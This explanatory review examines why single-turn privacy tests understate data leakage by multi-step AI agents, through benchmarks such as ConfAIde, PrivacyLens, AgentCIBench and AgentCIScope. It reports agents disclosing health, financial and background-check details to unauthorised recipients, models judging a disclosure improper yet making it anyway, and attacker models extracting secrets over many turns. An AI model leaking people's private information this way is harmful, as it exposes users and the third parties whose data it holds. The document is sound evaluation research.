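# Why single-turn privacy tests understate leakage by multi-step tool-using agents

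## What does a single-turn privacy test measure, and what does an agent do that it leaves out?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by searching the web, reading a mailbox, querying a database, sending a message or saving a note for later. Agents often need private material to do the tasks people give them. A privacy test checks whether a model passes that material to someone who should not have it. The simplest kind, the single-turn test, gives a model one prompt and scores its one response. This covers most of what a chatbot that only answers questions can leak, but an agent sends information to several parties before the user sees any answer. Privacy tests of this sort, whether for chatbots or agents, are a small part of the field. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) reviewed 1,322 privacy papers in *Position* and found that 92% concern memorised training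 data or the direct leakage of chats.

### How an agent works through a task

Most agents run on a simple loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then outputs either a message to the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call. After a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Many agents also write to a memory during the loop that later sessions can read.

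One model call and the action it takes make up a step. Everything from the request to the final answer is a run.

Each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one, so a document the agent opened at step two is still in the prompt at step nine, when the model may be writing a message to someone else and could reveal what the document says. Codex condenses the context only when it passes a set length.

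In a single-turn test, a turn is one model response. Bolin uses "turn" more broadly, to mean everything from the user's message to the agent's reply, which may include hundreds of tool calls.

### An example

Suppose Ines asks her assistant to rearrange her week and let her manager, Paul, know. The assistant reads three things:

- Her calendar, where two to four o'clock every Thursday is blocked. Paul can already see the slot, marked "busy".
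- A parking receipt from last Thursday afternoon for 14 Alder Street. Ines filed it with Paul among the month's expenses.
- A public directory, which lists a clinic at 14 Alder Street.

The assistant then searches the web for travel times, writes a memory record and sends Paul a message.

Paul is entitled to each of these facts. He already has two, and anyone can look up the third. From all three, he can infer that Ines is probably having medical treatment on Thursdays, which she has not told him. If the assistant writes that Ines has clinic appointments, it plainly discloses this. But it might instead write that Ines is at 14 Alder Street until four on Thursdays, so the review has moved to Friday. That message doesn't mention health, but Paul could work out that she is probably having treatment by looking up the address.

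### Channels and observers

A channel is a route by which information leaves the agent's context, and an observer is any party that receives some of it. Ines's assistant could use all of these:

| Channel | Who observes it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Search query | The search provider | "travel time 14 Alder Street Thursday 4pm" |
| Page request | The website and anyone who reads its logs | The web address of the clinic's directory entry |
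| Tool argument | Whoever runs the tool | New meeting times, sent to the calendar service |
| Message | A colleague or another agent | The note to Paul |
| Memory record | Later sessions, and other users if they share the memory | "Keep Thursdays 2–4 free: clinic" |
| Logs and files | Whoever administers the system | A copy of the receipt |
| Final answer | The user | "Done. I've moved your review and told Paul." |

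The final answer in the last row is spotless, and it goes to the one person who already knows everything.

Some of these channels are easy to overlook because the user never types what goes into them. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more queries when it uses outside search providers, and it may draw on saved memories to do so. If a user who once mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, the provider may receive "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". OpenAI does not pass on the account details or the IP address, so the provider learns a diet and a city but does not get the user's name from OpenAI. Opening a page can also disclose information, because the website receives the full URL requested and commonly logs it, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks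 a link* (2026). Memory can carry information far from its origin, since its sources include past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

An outside observer may see only part of this. A design principle of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, is that a tool's server receives only the context it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host application. An observer's view is the part of a run that the observer receives. Paul's view contains the message but not the search query, while the search provider's view contains the query but not the message. The key distinction between adversaries in *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) is whether they see only the final answer or also the queries, tool arguments and memory writes. A filter on the final answer does not remove private information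 from those other channels.

Researchers define "leaving" differently. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) separates exposure (an agent processes private data internally), leakage (the data cross a trust boundary without authorisation) and harm (someone unauthorised gets or exploits them). It also counts a message between two agents in the same system as a leak if it carries data the task did not require, because of data minimisation, the legal principle that even trusted parties should receive no more than they need. A company that owns both agents might reasonably call that exposure instead, and the choice has a large effect on the total number of leaks counted.

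### When a disclosure is a violation

The assistant has to tell Paul something, so not every disclosure is a privacy failure. Most recent tests sort acceptable from unacceptable disclosures using contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information within a social setting. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) lists the five parameters that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is passed on, called the transmission principle.

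*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a healthcare provider who shares a patient's medical history with an insurance company for marketing. The sender is the provider, the recipient is the insurer, the subject is the patient, the type is medical history and the terms are commercial use. If the provider sends the same history to a specialist for treatment, the flow is a normal part of medical care, though the information is just as sensitive. All five parameters have to fit the norms of the setting (*Privacy Conductor*, 2026), so one wrong parameter is enough for a violation.

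Permission to read information therefore doesn't include permission to share it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) applies this distinction to tool calls, noting that an agent may be right to use a postal address to arrange a delivery but wrong to include the same address in a product-support request. Similarly, Ines letting her assistant read the receipt doesn't settle whether it should put the address on it in a search query.

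The message to Paul is harder to judge because the verdict depends on how one classifies the information. The message mentions only a schedule, which Paul is allowed to know, but it counts as information about Ines's health if one includes what he can work out from it.

### What ConfAIde scored

ConfAIde, which Mireshghallah and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known early single-turn test of contextual integrity. It has four tiers of rising difficulty. In the first, the model rates how sensitive people would find ten kinds of information, such as a social security number. The second adds a recipient and a use, and the model rates whether sharing the information that way would meet people's expectations. The third tier has 270 short stories in which one person confides in another, who later has a reason to tell someone else. The model writes what the confidant should say. Human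 judges preferred disclosure in only nine of the stories.

The fourth tier comes closest to office work. Three people in a meeting discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a health problem or a surprise party, and agree that the colleague must not know. They also mention something everyone needs, such as a deadline. Then the colleague joins. The model receives the whole transcript and an instruction to preserve privacy in one prompt, and writes a summary for all attendees. A program then searches the summary for the words of the secret and of the public item. It checks for the public item because an empty summary would otherwise pass.

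GPT-4 leaked the secret in 39% of its summaries and ChatGPT in 57%. Those models are long out of date, but in a later talk, *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, Mireshghallah described newer frontier models' ConfAIde scores as basically flat, while their coding and mathematics scores climbed. Mireshghallah also recalled a live OpenAI demonstration in which ChatGPT wrote a Secret Santa email that told everyone who was giving what and asked them to keep it a surprise. Single-turn tests do catch a real failure, but only within one response. In the fourth tier, the program catches it only if the response contains the expected words, so the Alder Street message would probably pass.

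### What the score leaves out

The model in ConfAIde writes a summary and stops, while Ines's assistant writes a search query, then a memory record, then a message, and perhaps a reply when Paul asks whether Thursdays will be a problem next month too. Each of these is another chance to disclose the clinic's address, which is in the context every time. An assistant that keeps the address out of the first message can still reveal it in the reply.

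Scoring only the final answer also misses what an agent discloses through other channels, such as search queries. Suppose an agent had to summarise the meeting in ConfAIde and could use the web. It might search for the colleague's illness to check the spelling, then leave the illness out of the summary. The test would record a success even though the agent had revealed the illness to the search provider.

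A single-turn test also leaves out the agent's own search for evidence. *ConfAIde* puts the secret in the prompt. An agent chooses when to search and what to search for, so, as *Privacy Conductor* notes, nobody knows in advance which documents it will access. Neither Ines's calendar nor her receipt mentions a clinic, and the assistant learns of it by looking up the address in the directory. A test that supplied only the calendar and the receipt would understate the risk, because the model would have much less to reveal. But if the assistant would never have opened the directory, a prompt that includes the directory entry overstates the risk.

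How much a single-turn test leaves out therefore depends on its prompt. A bare question, such as whether an assistant should tell a manager about an employee's treatment, leaves out everything the agent does and measures little more than whether the model knows the norm. A prompt that includes the calendar, the receipt and the directory entry, along with an instruction to write the message to Paul, leaves out much less. It covers the evidence but not the later occasions or the other channels.

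*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental evidence that a single prompt containing all the tool outputs is a fair substitute for having an agent gather them step by step. In its benchmark, a model first picks from six tools and then receives the stored outputs of all its chosen tools at once. When the researchers gave two models the outputs in sequence instead, the leakage rate hardly changed. This result applies to stored outputs and to leaks in the final response. The researchers did not measure leakage in tool-call logs or memory.

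### What it means to understate leakage

A single-turn test measures a rate per response, *r*, which is the number of responses that disclose the secret divided by the number scored. Ines wants to know in what share of an assistant's runs on this job Paul's view reveals her treatment. That is a rate per run, with a separate value, *q*(*o*), for each observer *o*. Even if the test measures responses accurately, it understates leakage to an observer when someone reads *r* as *q*(*o*) and *q*(*o*) is higher.

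ConfAIde's results show how much a leak rate depends on what is counted. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize each transcript ten times. It leaked in 39% of the summaries, but 80% of the transcripts (16 of 20) produced at least one leaking summary. Neither figure is a leak rate per agent run, because the ten tries were repeats of one job and not ten steps within it. Confusing these units can also overstate leakage. On the third tier, GPT-4 leaked at least once in ten tries for 22% of stories, but Mireshghallah quotes that figure in a talk as how often the model reveals secrets.

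AI companies already report safety results both per query and over repeated attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an average per-query resistance of 99.79% to indirect prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. For attackers who keep trying over a conversation, it counts the model as successful only if the model resists all *n* attempts. These are security tests, but privacy tests involve the same choice of unit.

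The rate has to be measured per observer because Ines can't tell from a total who learned what. The search provider may learn that somebody is travelling from Alder Street on a Thursday without learning that it is Ines, while Paul knows who she is but never sees the query. Adding the two together would count a leak that neither of them received.

The definition does not guarantee that *q*(*o*) exceeds *r*. If Paul receives the scored response, and the agent writes it from the same context as in the test, then Paul's rate is at least *r*, because anything else he sees can only add to what he knows. But the context is seldom the same in a real run, where the assistant may have found the clinic or may never have looked for it.

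## Do the same models leak more when they act over many steps?

To test this in Ines's case, a researcher could give a model her calendar, the parking receipt and the directory entry in one prompt and ask it to write the message to Paul. The researcher could then let the same model find all three itself, over as many steps as it needed, and compare how often what Paul sees reveals the treatment. The model, its instructions, the secret, the recipient and the judge have to stay the same so that only the number of steps changes.

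The unit of counting also has to stay the same, whether it is a message or a run. Unfinished runs need care because an agent that runs out of steps before it writes to Paul hasn't leaked anything to him, but hasn't shown discretion either.

None of the studies below meets all of these conditions. In those that come closest, some models leaked more when they acted over many steps, and at least one leaked much less. The evidence is clearer that models differ enormously in how much they leak, and that a model can classify a disclosure as improper and still make it.

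### Knowing the norm and acting on it

A model doesn't need many steps to disclose something it would call private if asked. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected 493 cases in which passing on a piece of information would break a privacy norm. In one, John asks an assistant to email his manager, and John's calendar includes lunch with a recruiter. GPT-4 first worked through each case as an agent with simulated apps. The researchers kept the record of its tool calls and their results but removed the final action.

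Each tested model then used the record to answer whether sharing that information with that recipient would be acceptable, and to write the missing email or post. GPT-4 answered 98% of the questions correctly but still leaked in 26% of its actions. Claude 3 Sonnet got almost every question right and leaked in 38%. An instruction to protect privacy lowered GPT-4's leak rate by only two percentage points, and Llama 3 70B leaked slightly more with the instruction than without it.

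Those models are old, but the pattern persisted in at least one later generation. In *Privacy in Action*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with GPT-4o and an instruction to be discreet. GPT-4o judged 98.0% of the flows correctly but leaked in 33.1% of cases.

Answering the question is easier than writing the email because the question names the information and the recipient and requires only a yes or no. When writing the email, a model has to identify, without being prompted, the one item in a long record that doesn't belong. Wang and colleagues found that the reasoning before the leaks rarely mentioned privacy. The model typically treated all the information as relevant and then drafted the email.

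A test that only asks about norms therefore understates leakage badly. But this gap doesn't show whether more steps cause more leakage, because PrivacyLens is a single-turn test in which each model received an agent history produced by GPT-4 and wrote one action. Only its questions about norms come close to measuring an effect of length. Mistral 7B answered 94% of them correctly when it saw a bare description of the flow, and 63% when it saw the whole record. Stronger models did equally well with both.

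### From a recorded history to live tools

Wang and colleagues then turned part of PrivacyLens into a live test called PrivacyLens-Live. They loaded the emails and notes from the 150 cases that use Gmail and Notion, a note-keeping app, into test accounts, where the agent had to search for what it needed. In a second version, one agent sent the request and another found the material and replied.

They also tested a remedy called PrivacyChecker, a prompt that makes the model list every flow of information its answer might involve, using the five parameters of contextual integrity. The model decides whether each flow is acceptable and only then writes the answer. On the recorded histories, PrivacyChecker cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.1% to 8.3%, and the model's helpfulness score fell a little, from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3.

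The comparison between recorded and live cases used OpenAI's o3. Ranges in the table cover different places to put the check, such as the system prompt or a separate tool that the agent must call before sending.

| Setting | Leak rate with a general privacy instruction | Leak rate with PrivacyChecker |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded history, two tools | 17.4% | 7.3% |
| Live, two tools, one agent | 26.3% | 5.3–8.7% |
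| Live, two tools, two agents | 24.3% | 6.7–8.7% |
| Recorded history, three tools | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Live, three tools, two agents | 28.6% | 16.7% |

*Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, a summary by Microsoft Research, concludes from these figures that static benchmarks underestimate real-world risks. The model is the same throughout, and the live rates are higher in every comparison without PrivacyChecker. But the live tests differed in more than the number of steps. The live agents worked from a system prompt that told them how to search Gmail and Notion, and in the two-agent version the researchers also reworded the request.

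The cases may also differ, because Wang and colleagues don't say whether the 17.4% covers the same 150 cases as the live tests. That rate matches 86 of the full 493 cases but no whole number of cases out of 150, though neither do the live baseline rates. The three-tool comparison uses 36 new cases, so its gap of six percentage points is about two cases.

The individual runs better show why live agents might leak more. The recorded histories are short and tidy, while the live agents made failed and repeated searches. In one case, John has to answer Emily, who works at another company and has proposed a collaboration. His files contain a confidential strategic plan and a public presentation on industry trends. In cases like this, agents sometimes found the sensitive material but missed the public material, so they had little else to write about. When the researchers added a tool that fetched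 all the messages at once, the runs became cleaner and the agents protected privacy better.

This suggests that leakage depends less on the number of steps than on what the agent has found by the time it writes. An extra search could make a leak more likely by turning up a secret, or less likely by turning up something harmless that the agent can write instead.

While running searches, o3 seems to have been less likely to consider whether a flow was proper unless prompted, rather than worse at judging it. With the PrivacyChecker prompt in place, o3 leaked at about the same rate on live cases as on recorded ones. That prompt relies on o3's own judgement, so it probably would not have closed the gap if the extra steps had impaired that judgement.

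PrivacyChecker doesn't remove the gap between judging and acting. Wang and colleagues examined the 36 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 still leaked on the recorded histories. The model wrongly judged the flow acceptable in 18 of them. In another 11, it correctly judged the flow unacceptable but disclosed the information anyway.

### One output against twenty steps

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) comes closest to a matched comparison. Its benchmark, AgentCIBench, has 117 scenarios set in six personal apps. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to send Jane a list of the day's busy times from a calendar that includes an oncology follow-up and an interview with a competitor. In the main test, a model receives the contents of the apps as text and produces one output. In a second test, the model operates the apps itself, by clicking and typing, for up to 20 steps. Both tests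 use the same scenarios and scoring rules.

Models differed widely in the main test. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, although both completed most of their tasks. The average across 15 models was 67.9%. GPT-5.4's rate was only 18.8%, partly because it refused 41.9% of the scenarios. It leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted. Two OpenAI models released in July 2026, after the researchers had finalized the scenarios, leaked in 28.1% and 45.0% of the scenarios they attempted. These rates are high by design because Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that had made other models leak, so the rates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often an assistant leaks in daily use.

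The next table compares leak rates when a model produces one output with those when it can take up to 20 steps. The one-output rates cover all 117 scenarios, and the 20-step rates cover 50 of them. "Attempted" excludes refusals and, in the 20-step test, most runs that used up their steps before finishing.

| Model | All scenarios, one output | All scenarios, up to 20 steps | Attempted, one output | Attempted, up to 20 steps |
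|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.7% | 14.0% | 14.0% | 42.9% (6 of 14) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.2% | 22.0% | 54.5% | 80.0% (8 of 10) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 67.5% | – | 69.3% | 64.3% or 72.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 76.9% | – | 77.6% | 22.2% |

(Gemma has two figures in the last column because the paper gives different ones in two places.)

Goel and Gurevych conclude that leakage persists in live use and sometimes increases. For the two Claude models, the leakage rate increases only when some scenarios are excluded from the denominator. Across all scenarios, Opus leaked about as often as before, and Sonnet leaked less than half as often.

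Neither denominator is satisfactory. The rates for all scenarios understate leakage, since most runs hit the limit before the agent had finished. The rates for attempted scenarios are based on only 14 and 10 runs, which lean towards single-app tasks and so aren't a fair sample of the 50. Checking how often Opus leaked with one output on the same 14 scenarios would settle the question.

The paper offers a partial check of this. Opus leaked in seven of its 50 live runs, and in four of those scenarios it had also leaked with one output. Sonnet leaked in eleven, and in six of those it had also leaked with one output. In one scenario where Sonnet leaked only in the live run, the user asked it to tell their manager what was on for the day. Its message included one employee's performance warning, another's credit counselling and a third's prenatal screening results. Live operation is a plausible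 cause, but a model may also leak on a second try because its outputs vary, and the paper doesn't count the scenarios where a model leaked with one output but not in the live run.

The clearest counterexample is Qwen, whose leak rate on attempted scenarios fell by 55 points when it operated the apps itself. Goel and Gurevych report this result but don't discuss it. Both this fall and the Claude models' rise may occur because the scenarios an agent manages to attempt in 20 steps are not representative of the full set.

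The researchers also raised the limit from 20 to 50 steps for Gemma and Qwen. This is a cleaner test because both sets of runs are live and use the same scenarios. The leak rate on attempted scenarios rose from 72.0% to 76.5% for Gemma and from 22.2% to 25.0% for Qwen. With so few attempted runs, changes of this size could easily be chance.

### Run length in newer agents

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) tested eight models released in 2026, six of them in the second half of the year, on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks for an email telling an engineering manager where each job candidate stands. GPT-6 Astra found a note about a 2017 misdemeanour in one candidate's background check and included it in the email.

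The share of tasks with at least one leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The leak rate also varied with the software that runs the model's loop. Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, and in 43.6% in OpenClaw, an open-source alternative. A comparison between a bare prompt and an agent can therefore give different results depending on the agent software, even when the model is the same.

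Guo and colleagues had no single-turn version of their tasks, but they checked whether longer runs leaked more. They sorted each agent's tasks by run length and divided them into five equal groups. For most agents, the average share of protected items that leaked changed by less than 5% from the shortest group to the longest. Guo and colleagues conclude that length itself is not a major cause of leakage. Qiao and colleagues similarly found that giving a model its tool outputs in sequence hardly changed the leak rate.

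This result is good evidence against the idea that agents become steadily more prone to leaking as a run goes on, but it doesn't come from a controlled test, since the long and short runs were on different tasks. The selection of tasks may also have flattened the trend. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw, had already leaked, which would have excluded any easy tasks with short runs and no leaks. Because every run involved several steps, the result can't show how leakage changes between one step and several.

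The type of information made far more difference than the length of the run. On average, the agents leaked 84.7% of the personal preferences they were supposed to protect and 76.5% of the booking details, but only 17.1% of the credit card information. A single-turn test built around card numbers would therefore show little leakage because of the type of data, regardless of the number of steps. However, some of the high rates depend on debatable norms. A human annotator who checked a sample of the labels agreed with 94.3% of the decisions to protect an item, but thought that some personal preferences were fine to share with hotel staff.

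### A month on a simulated social network

*Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) reports that privacy violations across OpenAI's models rose from 19.95% in single-turn tests to 45.30% in a social setting.

Researchers built a simulated network modelled on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents, and ran two experiments on it. In the first, 2,533 agents used the network for 25 simulated days. Each had a public persona, tools for reading and posting, and the private profile of an invented human, with about 97 details on subjects such as health, money and work. Nobody attacked the agents or asked them to disclose anything.

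For the second experiment, the researchers froze the network and placed one agent at a time in a copy of it. They tested seven models, with limits of 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tool calls. Four of the five versions of the network contained planted posts in which an agent casually shared details about its human. The researchers gave these posts enough votes to put them at the top of their communities.

The 19.95% comes from neither experiment. It is a result from CIMemories, a benchmark for assistants that hold memories about a user. Priyanshu and colleagues did borrow ten of its profiles and adapt its method of judging, but the comparison still fails on several counts:

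- The tasks are different. An agent chatting in public has no particular recipient and no message it needs to write.
- Most versions of the network contained posts designed to make disclosure look normal, so the rise mixes the effect of many steps with the effect of bad examples.
- CIMemories counts the personal attributes a model wrongly reveals, while Priyanshu and colleagues check posts and replies one by one. They don't explain how they arrived at 45.30%.

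The rate in the first experiment was far lower. About 2,500 of the 111,209 posts and replies, or roughly 2%, disclosed something from a private profile (the paper also gives a baseline of 1.8%). But the average agent wrote 44 posts and replies over the month, which works out to about one leak per agent. Whether leaks were rare therefore depends on whether they are counted per post or per person whose details an agent holds.

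These figures also depend on how the judge counted leaks. The judge saw each post with its author's private profile but not the surrounding thread, and marked whether the post revealed anything in ten areas. General identity accounted for the most leaks. An agent that mentions its human's name in a community for introductions would count as leaking. Priyanshu and colleagues say readers should treat their counts as an upper bound.

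The second experiment could have provided a matched comparison on its own, since it varied the budget while holding the model, profiles and judge fixed. Priyanshu and colleagues report that leakage generally rose with the budget for most models. By 50 tool calls, several models leaked at rates of around 50–60%, and stronger ones at around 20–30%. But they don't give the rates at each budget or say whether the percentages refer to posts or runs. If they refer to runs, a rise would be expected simply because longer runs contain more posts. A rise in the rate per post would be more worrying, because it would mean that the agents were becoming less careful.

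#### Does disclosure spread?

In the first experiment, a reply leaked 12.8% of the time if the reply before it had leaked, and 1.6% of the time if it hadn't. Priyanshu and colleagues call this social contagion, meaning that an agent becomes more likely to disclose after seeing others do so. If they are right, leakage can grow during a run, and a single-turn test would miss this growth unless its prompt included others' disclosures.

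Another explanation is that some threads invite disclosure from everyone. More than 16% of items leaked in the introductions community, compared with under 2% in communities about technical topics such as agents' tools. Two leaks in a row in an introductions thread may therefore reflect the topic rather than imitation. The planted posts could help separate these explanations because the researchers chose where to put them, but the paper doesn't report leak rates by the number of planted posts.

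#### Do privacy instructions help?

In half of the runs in the second experiment, the system prompt included an instruction not to disclose private information. The instruction reduced the number of leaking posts and replies from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o and from 2,889 to 2,194 for GPT-5 mini. The reduction was much larger for GPT-5, from 2,296 to 482.

The content of the instruction also matters. Goel and Gurevych tried three more specific prompts on three models in their one-output test. One required the model to name the recipient and the norms that apply to them before writing. It cut leakage on attempted scenarios from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the models completed more of their tasks. Like PrivacyChecker, this prompt makes the model consider who will receive the information, which a general request for discretion may not do.

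### When someone is after the secret

Unlike most of these tests, those in *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) include a user who tries to get the secret out of the agent. One language model plays the agent, such as a hospital billing assistant, which has a patient's profile and instructions on which items it may disclose. A second model plays the user. It plans how to obtain a protected item, asks a question that fits the supposed task, and revises the plan after each answer. In one exchange, the user asks whether any family considerations are relevant to the patient's cardiac risk, and the agent reveals a fatal heart attack on the mother's side of the family.

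These attacks obtained the secret in up to 75% of conversations, including cases where carefully written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) had failed. An attacking model with 70 billion parameters was nearly twice as likely to succeed as one with 8 billion.

The chance of a leak on any one turn peaked after 10 to 20 exchanges and then declined. Each conversation ended at the first leak, so the later turns came only from conversations in which the agent had already gone many turns without leaking. The decline therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a given agent becomes less likely to leak as a conversation goes on.

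More turns clearly help an attacker, who can learn from each answer and choose a better question. An assistant's own searches and tool calls don't have this effect, so the 75% is not an estimate of what happens when an agent takes longer over a task. It is more relevant to what happens after Ines's assistant has sent its message. If Paul is curious and keeps asking about Thursdays, a test that scored only the first message would miss whatever the assistant told him next.

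## How does a small risk at each step add up over a run?

An agent can leak more over a longer run even if the risk at each step stays the same, because it has more chances to leak. How quickly the overall risk grows depends on the risk at each step and on whether leaks tend to occur in the same runs or in different ones.

### The arithmetic for independent steps

Suppose an agent has the same chance *p* of leaking at every step, and that the steps are independent, so a leak at one step makes a leak at another neither more nor less likely. The agent gets through one step without leaking with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* steps with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that it leaks at least once is therefore:

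1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An agent with a 2% risk of leaking private data at each step will leak at least once in 64% of 50-step runs.

| Risk per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.6% | 5.8% | 26.0% | 70.0% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 63.6% | 98.2% |

The total risk is close to *n* times *p* while it is small. It then levels off, because a run that leaks more than once is still counted only once. If the risk differs from step to step, the total is one minus the product of each step's chance of not leaking.

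The *n* to use is usually smaller than the number of steps in the run. A step counts only if the agent has the secret in its context and sends something to the observer in question. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about safety violations in general, with a bound that counts safety-critical opportunities rather than turns of dialogue. Ines's assistant might take 50 steps but write to Paul only twice. At 2% per message, the chance that Paul receives a leak is about 4%. If the search provider receives 20 queries at the same risk per query, the chance that it receives a leak is about 33%.

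For any risk above zero, the formula approaches 100% as the run gets longer. This can lead to alarming conclusions that have little bearing on real runs. *SafetyDrift* (2026), for example, models an agent's run as a series of risk states that can only get worse, and finds that every unsupervised agent eventually commits a violation. The paper acknowledges that this result follows from the model's design. The probability of a leak within the number of steps an agent actually takes is more useful.

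### When the steps are not independent

Steps in a run share a model, a context and often a secret, so leaks at different steps are unlikely to be independent. Without independence, the per-step risks give only a range for the chance that a run leaks at least once. That chance is at least the risk at the riskiest step, because a leak there means the run has leaked. It is at most the sum of the per-step risks, because the sum counts every leaking run at least once.

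If each of 50 steps has a 2% chance of a leak, the share of runs that leak at least once can be anywhere from 2% to 100%. It is 2% if the same one run in 50 leaks at every step, and 100% if every run leaks exactly once, with the leaks spread evenly over the steps.

When an assistant leaks the same fact repeatedly within a run, the share of runs with a leak falls towards the low end of its possible range. Suppose an assistant leaks at half of its steps on one job in 25 and never leaks on the other 24. Its average risk per step is 2%, but only 4% of its 50-step runs contain a leak, far fewer than the 64% that independence predicts.

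Guo and colleagues found evidence of this kind of clustering, though between runs rather than steps. They had each agent do all 936 tasks five times. The last column of the table shows the rate expected over five runs, given the one-run rate, if every task were equally risky and the runs were independent.

| Agent | Leaked in the first run | Leaked in at least one of five | Predicted by independence |
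|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 49.4% | 68.7% | 96.7% |

Repetition added between 4 and 19 percentage points across the 12 agents Guo and colleagues tested. For the three in the table, that is far less than the formula predicts. Each run started afresh, so the leaks must cluster by task, with some tasks almost always producing a leak and others almost never. Steps within one run have even more in common, which suggests that their leaks cluster too, although Guo and colleagues didn't measure that.

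Other work on long runs also suggests that one value of *p* for every step is too simple. In the 357 recorded runs used in *SafetyDrift*, agents on communication tasks had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps once they had reached even a mild risk state. On technical tasks, the chance stayed below 5% from any state. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Most runs by capable models made a profit, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. These business failures show the same pattern of trouble concentrated in a few runs, though they are not leaks.

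If a leak at one step makes a leak at another less likely, the chance of at least one leak in a run moves closer to the sum of the per-step risks. For example, an assistant that has already given Paul the Alder Street address may have no reason to give it again. For the same per-step risks, the leaks are then spread over more runs.

#### Does one disclosure make the next more likely?

One leak can make another more likely, as when agents on the simulated social network leaked more often in reply to a leak. But the effect on the total risk is easy to get wrong. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *PRISM*, studied leaks of passwords and other credentials in a chain of four agents with a shared context. At least one secret leaked in 71.2% of their tasks, which they designed to provoke leaks. They use the formula above and call its independence assumption conservative, reasoning that an agent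 is more likely to repeat a secret that the previous agent has repeated.

If one leak makes later leaks more likely, we should expect more leaks, but not more runs with at least one leak, because the higher chance applies only to runs that already contain one. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of leaking at step one. At step two, its chance is 10% if it hasn't leaked and 50% if it has. The chance of at least one leak is 19%, the same as if the chance at step two were always 10%. A researcher who measured the average rate at step two would get 14%, and putting that into the formula for independent steps would overestimate the chance of at least one leak as 23%.

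An earlier disclosure raises the chance of a first leak to someone else. If Ines's assistant writes "clinic" in a note to itself, Paul hasn't learned anything yet, but the word will be in the context when the assistant writes to him. The risk in that message may be higher than a single-turn test with a fresh prompt would find. If so, the formula understates the risk to Paul because its *p* is too low.

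### What a perfect score leaves open

Even a single-turn test that finds no leaks may not rule out a large risk per run. Suppose a model completes 500 single-turn items without leaking. Its true leak rate could be zero, but a model with a 0.6% rate would also pass all 500 about one time in 20. The test therefore rules out only rates above about 0.6% at 95% confidence.

If each of 50 independent steps has a 0.6% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak in the run is about 26%. If the steps are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from 0.6% to 30%. These figures show how little 500 clean responses can rule out, even if the test items resemble the steps of a real run. They are not estimates of how often the model leaks.

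The 26% upper limit is high because 500 steps amount to only ten runs of 50, and ten complete runs without a leak would give the same limit. To lower the limit for a 50-step run to 1%, a researcher would need about 15,000 single-turn items with no leaks, assuming the steps are independent. Testing complete runs would take only about 300 runs with no leaks and wouldn't require that assumption.

### Forty tasks for one user

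*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) shows how risk accumulates when an assistant does many separate tasks for the same person. It uses ten fictional users, each with about 147 personal facts covering nine areas of life, including health, money, housing and legal trouble. Each user also has about 46 tasks, such as applying for a bank loan or negotiating a lease. For each task, the model receives all the user's facts as memories and writes a message to the recipient.

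Whether a fact is appropriate to share depends on the task. High blood pressure, for example, belongs in a request for a medical check-up but not in a message to a financial adviser. The researchers had GPT-5 label each fact for each task from three viewpoints: someone very protective of privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. GPT-5 made ten judgements from each viewpoint, and the researchers kept a label only if all 30 agreed. On average, a task had about seven facts to share and 84 to withhold, and the scoring excluded the rest.

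The benchmark measures the share of facts that a model revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, counts a fact as revealed only if the message states it explicitly and in full. In one leak, a message to a financial aid office gave the date the user's doctor had increased a blood pressure medication.

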